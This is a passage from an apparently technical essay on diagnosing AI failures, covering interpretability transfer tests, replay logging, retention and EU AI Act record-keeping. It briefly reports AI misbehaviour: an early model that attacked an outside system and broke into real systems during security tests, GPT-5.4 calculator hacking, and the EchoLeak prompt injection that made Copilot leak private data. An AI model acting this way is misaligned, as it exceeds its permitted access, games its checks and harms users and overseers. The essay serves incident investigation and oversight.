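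When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original components again, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. This looked encouraging for research on short prompts, since the same components seemed to perform the task in each format.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) complicates that conclusion. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt on the same task and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. The order of the names mattered most in GPT-2, while changes in wording mattered most in Pythia, another small model. Across clusters, the same attention heads received different signals and picked out the right name in different ways. Finding the same component in a short test and a full transcript is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

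Wu and colleagues found a sharper split when GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The sentence templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. The team concludes that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

However, circuits with different parts can do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, even though the circuits looked specialized. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The lack of overlap that Wu and colleagues found therefore suggests separate mechanisms but doesn't prove them. A better test is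 whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt can explain the model's behavior on another.

Rai and colleagues ran that test on 136 pairs of prompt variants, using four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This is a concern when shortening a transcript, because cutting the text before a crucial fact moves that fact closer to the beginning.

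They also showed that a circuit with a high score can combine two mechanisms. A circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box questions, and a circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on arithmetic. But a circuit extracted from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. If an investigator pools failures from short tests with failures from real conversations, she may get one convincing circuit that combines two unrelated causes.

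All these experiments used fairly small models and inputs of a few sentences at most. They show that the mechanism can change with the prompt, but not how often this happens in a model the size of Claude.

### When a conversation changes what a direction means

The length of a conversation can also change what an internal signal means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of activity in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. They found one using questions asked without any prior conversation and others asked after the user had told the model to give the opposite answer to every question. They then replayed long conversations, including one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and asked questions at each turn.

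The pattern still separated true from false answers to basic science questions, but it reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, so that false answers registered as true. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, but a science-fiction story, presented as a story, had a much weaker one. An investigator who replaces a conversation with a narrative summary may therefore fail to reproduce the internal change.

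Lampinen and colleagues also pushed the model's activity along such a direction. This had the expected effect without a conversation and after one of the long conversations, but the opposite effect after another. A repair developed on a short prompt could therefore make the failure worse in the conversation that prompted the investigation.

### The transfer test

An investigator can check whether a mechanism from a short test explains the incident in three steps:

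1. Find the component in the reduced reproduction, using patching or an attribution graph.
2. Disable it there for the whole answer, for instance by replacing its activation with its average over ordinary prompts, and measure the failure rate over many runs.
3. Disable it in the same way in the full replay, and compare the failure rates with and without it.

The second step is necessary because patching usually measures the scores for one token, while a failure rate is calculated from complete answers. All three steps require access to the model's weights, so only the developer or someone it authorizes can carry them out on a closed model such as Claude.

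In the airline example, the engineer might reword her short question as "How do I claim my illness refund?", which assumes that the refund exists. The chatbot now makes the false promise in 40% of runs, with no policy page to consult. Inside the model, she finds a component like one that Anthropic described in Claude in 2025. By default, Claude declines to answer, but features that signal a familiar subject can switch this default off. Sometimes they do so when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about it, and Claude then makes something up. The engineer disables the component in both settings, with these invented results:

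| | Short test | Full replay |
|---|---|---|
| Component active | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Component disabled | 10 of 200 (5%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |

Disabling the component removes seven-eighths of the failures in the short test. If it were equally important in the incident, disabling it would have reduced the failures in the full replay to 7 or 8 runs, but 56 runs still failed. The component causes the guessing in the short test, but it does not explain the incident, in which the chatbot was repeating an outdated page.

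The engineer should be more careful about claiming that the component played no part. With 200 runs in each condition, the true change in the full replay could plausibly range from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 7. If she got the same rates from 2,000 runs in each condition, the range would narrow to a fall of 5 points to a rise of 1.

### Backup pathways

Disabling a component may also barely change the failure rate because another part of the model takes over its role. *Interpretability in the Wild* found several attention heads that did the same job as others, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they studied. Suppose that disabling component A lowers the full-replay failure rate from 30% to 28%, disabling component B lowers it to 29%, and disabling both lowers it to 4%. Either component is enough to produce most of the failures, so an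 engineer who tested only A would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. The same problem arises when either of two lines in a system prompt can cause a failure alone.

She may not know that B exists, but she can still test whether adding A causes the failure. With the corrected policy page, the full replay fails in only 3% of runs. If she copies A's activation from a failing run into these runs and the failure rate rises to nearly 30%, A can produce the failure even though removing it doesn't prevent it. If the rate stays near 3%, she has a much better reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

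The intervention may also have stopped working in the longer text, as it did in one of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. To check, the engineer can keep the full transcript but ask about a policy that the search tool cannot find, so that the chatbot has to guess. If disabling the component reduces guessing there, the intervention still works at that length, and the unchanged refund failures are evidence about their cause.

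### Damage to general ability

The opposite error occurs when disabling a component stops the failure by harming the model. For example, in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Dallas, suppressing the Dallas features and suppressing the features for naming a capital both stopped Claude from answering "Austin". In the first case it named another state's capital, and in the second it gave an answer that was not a capital. Someone who recorded only whether "Austin" appeared would have treated the two interventions as equivalent.

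The engineer therefore needs to count what replaces the failure. Suppose that disabling another component in the full replay cuts false promises from 60 to 6 in 200 runs:

| | False promise | Correct answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component active | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| Disabled, model intact | 6 | 190 | 4 |
| Disabled, model damaged | 6 | 50 | 144 |

The last two rows both show a 3% failure rate, but only the second-to-last row supports the diagnosis. In the last row, the chatbot mostly rambles or changes the subject, so it makes few promises of any kind. DeepSeek's lower rate of forbidden tool calls was a milder case of the same problem, since it came mostly from using tools less.

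Running ordinary customer questions with the component disabled will show whether disabling it causes wider damage. The engineer should also disable a few unrelated components of similar size, to learn how much that alone lowers the failure rate. Finally, she should try a different way of disabling the suspected component, because Makou and colleagues warn that setting an activation to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt can give materially different results.

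### The case for short prompts

Long transcripts are hard to analyze, which is a reason to start with short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues could exchange Texas for California because the prompts about Dallas and Oakland differed in a single word, which left few other explanations for the new answer. In a real conversation, changing one fact may alter the model's next reply and everything after it. Researchers can also write hundreds of variants of a short prompt and see which parts of a mechanism persist. In a joint review by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" because each one covers a single prompt. They add that researchers often have to study many related prompts together to find general algorithms.

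Full transcripts are also a poor place to search without a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' capabilities. An investigator who tried to trace every step of a thirty-hour agent run might never finish. The transfer test takes much less work, since she only has to disable one known component and count failures.

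Short prompts are justified for a given incident when their results carry over to the full transcript. Suppose disabling the component had cut failures in the full replay from 30% to 4%, correct answers had replaced those failures, and disabling unrelated components had had little effect. The engineer would then have had good evidence that both settings shared a mechanism, and she could have developed the repair on the short test and confirmed it on the full replay.

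A partial drop is also useful. If the rate fell from 30% to 15%, about half of the failures would depend on the component, and the short test would be valid for studying those failures. To find the cause of the rest, the engineer could shorten the transcript again with the component disabled, so that the new test cannot fail for the reason she has already found.

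## What to log so that a failure can be replayed

The transfer test needs a full replay, which is possible only if the system was already saving the right records when the incident happened. An investigator cannot recover a tool output that nobody kept, even by rerunning the failed conversation hundreds of times.

### Reading, replaying and repeating exactly

Many logs record enough for a reader to follow what happened, including what the user asked, which tools the model called and what it answered. From such a log, the invented airline could confirm that its chatbot had promised a refund, and an engineer could start guessing why.

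To test a guess about what caused a failure, an investigator has to replay the case. The log must therefore also include the complete input, all the settings and the exact model version, and that model must remain available. If she suspects an error in a policy page, for example, she can run the case 200 times, correct the page, and run it 200 times again.

*Exact numerical repetition*, in which the model produces the same tokens the customer received, also requires the seed, the hardware, the software build, and either the batch sizes at the time or kernels whose output doesn't depend on batch size. Most investigations can do without it, since a failure rate measured on slightly different hardware is usually close enough. Faults in the serving system are the exception. For example, Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault depended on chip type and batch size, so a replay on other hardware would not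 have reproduced it.

Trying to repeat an output exactly also tests the log. If the model produces the same long answer, the log almost certainly contains everything that mattered. If the answer is different, the engineer can't tell whether the log is missing something or the rounding differed.

An easier check works without identical hardware. The log stores the probability of each token in the original answer. The engineer later feeds the model that same answer, a technique called teacher forcing, and compares the new probabilities with the logged ones. Suppose the chatbot copied the outdated page and offered a refund "within 60 days", and the log records a probability of 0.93 for "60". If the probability in the replay is 0.02, rounding is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the page is probably missing from the replay's input. The probabilities for a 1,000-token answer take up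 about 4 kilobytes, but the provider has to make them available.

### The record, field by field

The table lists each field a replay needs, a wrong diagnosis the field helps prevent, and who usually holds the data. The *deployer* is the company that offers the chatbot or agent, such as the airline, and the *provider* is the company that runs the model.

| Field | Wrong diagnosis it helps to prevent | Usual holder |
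|---|---|---|
| Complete input as sent | The model guessed, when it was repeating an outdated page | Deployer; provider for anything its API adds |
| System prompt, with its version | A published line caused the failure, when other instructions were running | Deployer |
| History after any trimming | The model has a weak memory, when software deleted its reasoning | Whoever trims it, often the provider |
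| Reasoning | The model did not reason, when the interface hid its reasoning | Provider |
| Tool definitions | The model chose not to look something up, when it had no tool for it | Deployer |
| Raw tool outputs, including errors | The model ignored the facts, when a service failed to return them | Deployer or the tool's operator |
| Tool state before and after | The model made a change that somebody else had made | User, deployer or the tool's operator |
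| Settings, including defaults | The failure does not exist, when the test's temperature hides it | Deployer; provider for defaults |
| Exact model version | A shorter prompt removed the failure, when a new model did | Provider |
| Server, hardware and software build | The prompt is at fault, when some of the servers are | Provider |
| Active experiments | The bug does not exist, when an internal experiment suppresses it | Whoever runs the experiment |
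| Timestamps | Long sessions cause forgetting, when an hour's break does | All parties |

The airline's software sends messages and tool definitions to the provider's API, which turns them into the text the model receives and may add to that text or trim it. The airline can log only what it sent, and sending the same request again reproduces the model's input only if the provider has not changed how the API assembles it. The provider should therefore log the assembled text, or at least the version of the code that assembles it.

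A version number for a system prompt is useful only if nobody can edit the text it refers to. A company can store each prompt once with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the prompt changes, and include that hash in the record of every response. This can avoid doubts like those over the wording of Grok's instructions.

Records of tool outputs need to include failed calls. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. If the log contained only questions and answers, the model would seem careless at random. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an agent buys two tickets for a customer who asked for one, the cart's earlier contents may show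 that she had already added one.

Defaults are easy to miss because they don't appear in the request. A deployer that never sets the temperature has no value to log, and if the provider later changes the default, the same request will run at a different temperature.

Investigators should keep the same record of their own tests. They can then compare it with the record of the incident and list every logged condition that differs. Anthropic's staff lacked such a list in spring 2026, when two experiments hid the Claude Code history bug from them. The list would have shown that staff and customers were running different software, though not that the experiments were hiding the bug.

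### Joining records that different parties hold

No single party has all the information needed to replay a failure. Users may be the only ones who know which permissions they gave an agent, which cookies their browser accepts or which Python libraries they have installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer such details, as many software packages already do. Even a full set of browser snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The provider can find out more when it also supplies the browser, as OpenAI did with its Operator agent.

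A deployer may be able to replay a model's reasoning without being able to read it, as with Anthropic's encrypted blocks. Ezell and colleagues consider reasoning useful for finding almost any kind of cause when a system fails, but warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

Only the provider knows which server handled a request. To match that information to the deployer's record of the conversation, both must have stored the same identifier for the response. Similarly, a user who reports a problem through OpenAI's feedback process can include the conversation's ID, which lets OpenAI find its own logs. A provider could also return a short code with every response, identifying the server, the software build and the active experiments. The deployer would need to store the code but not understand it.

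### What to report and what to retain

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into *system factors*, such as training and system prompts, *contextual factors*, such as tools and web pages, and *cognitive errors*, which are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. According to their table, user prompts and details about tools help identify contextual factors, while logs from the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools, help identify system factors. Reasoning, responses and timestamps help identify all three.

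They also separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask:

| | Include in the report | Retain for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
| System | Exact model and system version, temperature, seed, links to public documentation | Details of training, a log of changes for each version, and access to the code or the model where the incident justifies it |
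| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions, access requirements | Calls, returned data, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The split protects users' privacy. With a report of this kind, investigators can group incidents by model version or tool, but they can't replay them because the redacted logs lack part of the input.

Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, a vulnerability called EchoLeak that Microsoft has fixed. The public advisories don't establish why Copilot followed the instructions. According to Ezell and colleagues, it may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognized the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. Training a model to distinguish hidden instructions from user requests would help only in the first case, so investigators would need the email,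 the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning to judge whether a fix addressed the cause.

The log of changes matters because several changes can cause a failure together. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator whose log listed only the largest change would probably have blamed that change alone.

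In their table, Ezell and colleagues mark only two items as primarily useful for reconstructing an incident: the system's configuration and access to the model. A company that kept only those could not replay anything, because it would also need the complete inputs, as the paper's text makes clear. The table has no row for active experiments or trimmed history. Ezell and colleagues do ask for the original "runtime environment" in the text, and Anthropic's later incidents show how much that phrase has to cover.

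### What tracing software records by default

Many companies will not design a record of their own and will instead use whatever their monitoring software collects. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a *span*, the record of one operation, such as a call to a model. In April 2026 the conventions were still in development and sorted the fields like this:

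| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider's name |
| Required in some cases | Requested model, conversation identifier, seed |
| Recommended | Temperature, top-p, model that answered, token counts, response identifier |
| Off unless a developer turns it on | System instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, retrieved documents |

With these defaults, the airline's engineer would learn which model answered and when, that its temperature was 1.0, and that it had received 3,000 tokens. She would have no record of the refund, so she couldn't understand the failure from reading the log, let alone replay it.

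OpenTelemetry leaves out the content because it is often large and sensitive, and because a company may want different people to have access to operational data and to customers' messages. This is a sensible default for software that many developers install without studying it. For live services with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span. A company that does this can replay its incidents if it keeps the content long enough.

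Turning on every option still leaves gaps:

- The software may shorten or filter messages. A shortened log can look complete to a reader, so it should also include the original length and a hash of the full text.
- The field for a tool's result covers successful calls. For a failed call, the span has a short label such as "timeout". The full error message may survive only in the next request to the model, and only if the log includes that request's messages.
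- The record of a retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it need not contain the text. If the airline has corrected the page since the incident, the identifier now leads to the corrected version.
- The general table for model calls has no field for the provider's hardware, software build or active experiments.

OpenTelemetry recommends logging both the model that the developer requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that produced the response, such as "gpt-4-0613". The second name identifies the version that ran, even if the provider later points the general name to a different one. OpenTelemetry also recommends logging the number of input tokens that the server read from its cache, which would have fallen in sessions with the Claude Code history bug.

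### How much storage a full record needs

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, with an average input of 50,000 tokens. A token takes about 4 bytes, whether the software stores it as English text or as a number, so the inputs come to

1,000,000 × 50,000 × 4 = 200 billion bytes,

or 200 GB a day before compression. A year of inputs takes 73 TB, which fits on a handful of large hard drives, not counting backups.

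Most of this data is repeated, because the deployer's software resends the whole conversation with every message. An agent that makes 99 requests in a session, starting with 1,000 tokens and adding 1,000 each time, sends an average of 50,000 tokens per request and 4.95 million in total, but only 99,000 of those are new. Storing each piece once would cut the volume fiftyfold, from 200 GB a day to 4 GB.

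To remove the repetition, the software splits each input into blocks, stores each distinct block once under its hash, and saves an ordered list of hashes for each request. A system prompt shared by a million requests is then stored only once. The list must describe the input the model received. A simpler scheme would store only the new messages and join them later to rebuild the history. In the Claude Code incident, that scheme would have restored the deleted reasoning, and the investigator would have unknowingly replayed a healthy session. A list that the server made after trimming the history would have shown which blocks of reasoning were missing.

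Tool state can take far more space to store than text. For a programming agent, the deployer can store the project's version number and any changes made since that version instead of copying every file. The deployer usually cannot save the state of an outside service, so it has to log the service's raw outputs instead. A replay that makes different calls from the original run will need simulated tools.

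Companies can also keep some records longer than others. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account or reads weapons-related material. A company that logs 200 GB a day would need 146 TB to keep everything for two years, but only about 9 TB if it kept the riskiest 2% for two years and everything else for 30 days.

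This plan is weak because someone has to decide in advance which uses are risky. Few people would have listed replies about baseball before Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in them. A company can partly make up for this by also keeping a random 1% of all traffic. At a million requests a day, that sample would include three or four daily cases of a failure as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, along with many normal runs for comparison. The sample can't replace keeping everything for a while, because any particular user's incident has only a 1% chance of being in it.

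Tracing software may decide at the start of an operation whether to keep a record of it. For a model call, OpenTelemetry lists the operation type, provider, requested model and server address as facts that can inform that decision. None of them shows whether the answer will be bad, so a company that wants to keep records of its failures has to wait for the answer before discarding any.

### Retention periods and zero-retention contracts

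Storage is cheap, so privacy often limits logging more than cost does. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic extended its default 30-day retention period to as much as two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies.

Keeping logs for 30 days can be too short. When Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code faults on April 23, 2026, a 30-day log would have reached back only to March 24. An investigator would have had only two days of sessions from before the history bug to compare with the affected ones, and nothing from before March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. Some incidents take much longer to surface. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked an outside system in January, and Anthropic found the transcript in August.

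Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period for keeping logs, which the company extends when an incident needs further investigation. This works if somebody notices the incident before the default period ends. People are more likely to notice a visible failure in time, such as Grok's posts, than a gradual decline in quality.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store their data unless the law requires it, and so has nothing to replay. Ezell and colleagues propose strict eligibility rules, which might reduce misuse, but customers who qualify will still have incidents, and some of those customers will handle the most sensitive data. The customer could log the conversation while the provider keeps only technical details that contain none of the customer's text, such as the server and software build. A shared response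 identifier would connect the two records.

### Redaction and access

A company may remove personal details before sharing a record with an outsider, but redaction changes the model's input and can distort the results, as OpenAI suspected in its own replays. In the airline example, blacking out all the dates might hide when the customer cancelled, and the terms on the outdated page might depend on that date.

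Someone with access to the original can measure the damage. The engineer might replay the case in several versions, with these invented results:

| Version of the input | False promises in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 60 |
| Names and dates blacked out | 21 |
| Names and dates replaced consistently with invented ones | 58 |

The airline should give outsiders the version with invented details, which fails about as often as the original. The engineer should also check that correcting the policy page reduces failures by a similar amount in that version and the original. An outsider who received only the blacked-out version could not make this comparison and would conclude that the failure was much rarer than it was.

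For serious incidents, investigators may need the unredacted record and the model itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them work at the company's premises or through a special interface that exposes more of the model than the public API does. This keeps sensitive data in one place, but few people can then check the findings. Ezell and colleagues therefore call for some public accountability, such as publishing part of the data or regular summaries of trends.

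Companies also have reasons not to keep good records. Ezell and colleagues point out that unclear liability law for AI incidents can discourage thorough reporting. A log that helps an engineer find a fault could also help a customer prove in court that the company caused it. But a company without logs will struggle to show that it was not at fault.

### Keeping old models available

A perfect log is of limited use once the model is no longer available, and keeping the weights is not expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 TB, the same as ten days of the uncompressed inputs in the earlier estimate. Running the model is harder because it needs compatible chips, a particular compiler and the original serving code. Providers retire models partly to free chips for newer ones. But an investigation doesn't need the model to run all day as a public service,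 so the provider could archive the weights with their serving software and restart the model for a few hours when an investigator needs it.

The archive should also include the serving software, because even a bug fix, like Anthropic's to its sampling code in 2025, can change the model's answers. It also makes sense to test the archived model from time to time, since a system that nobody has started for two years may no longer run.

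Providers should also archive models they have not released. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 were among the models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's security tests. Copies from partway through training are useful too, since Anthropic used one to test how training had affected Mythos 5. Fifty copies of a trillion-parameter model would take up 100 TB, which is manageable for a company that trains models of that size.

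### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed them in July 2026. The new dates depend on whether a system is high-risk because of its use, as with software that screens job applicants (Annex III of the Act), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

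| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems that can log events automatically (Article 12) | Providers | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers | August 2, 2026 |

In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts the AI system on the market, and a different company may run the model.

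The logs required by the EU AI Act would not be enough to replay a failure. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify what data to record, and leaves companies to work that out from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. A company could plausibly comply by logging times, actions and warnings but no prompts.

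The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not require these systems to keep inputs that produced no match, so if a system failed to recognize someone it should have found, the investigator might have nothing to replay.

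Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* show that the retention rules apply only to logs under a company's control. A deployer therefore has no duty to obtain the model's hidden reasoning or routing data from another company. Data-protection law can also shorten the six-month retention period. Even the full six months would have been too short for the January attack that Anthropic found in August, if these rules had covered it.

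Many systems fall outside the rules. A refund chatbot or a programming assistant, for example, is not normally high-risk. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the duty to report serious incidents starts on August 2, 2026. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027. Once the duty applies in practice, a provider will normally have at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report at first. This allowance is realistic, since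 Anthropic needed more than a week just to find the Claude Code history bug.

Article 73 also requires a provider to notify the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. After giving notice, a company in xAI's position could still delete the suspect instructions to test whether they mattered. The article does not require it to keep a copy of the old version.

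Companies still lack final guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. The European Commission announced a draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*), after the EU AI Act's August 2 deadline. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for such models is closer to what an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which preceded the final version and committed companies to a root cause analysis and an account of the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". That wording allows a company with poor logs to report very little. According to the 2026 regulation, codes of practice also have limited legal effect, and following one does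 not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to give it access to their AI systems and to retain data. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions, so it could reach services like ChatGPT or Grok on X. Retention orders are meant for checking compliance with the Act, but the retained data might also help explain a failure. An order can't recover deleted records, so there may be nothing left to preserve once a 30-day retention period has passed.
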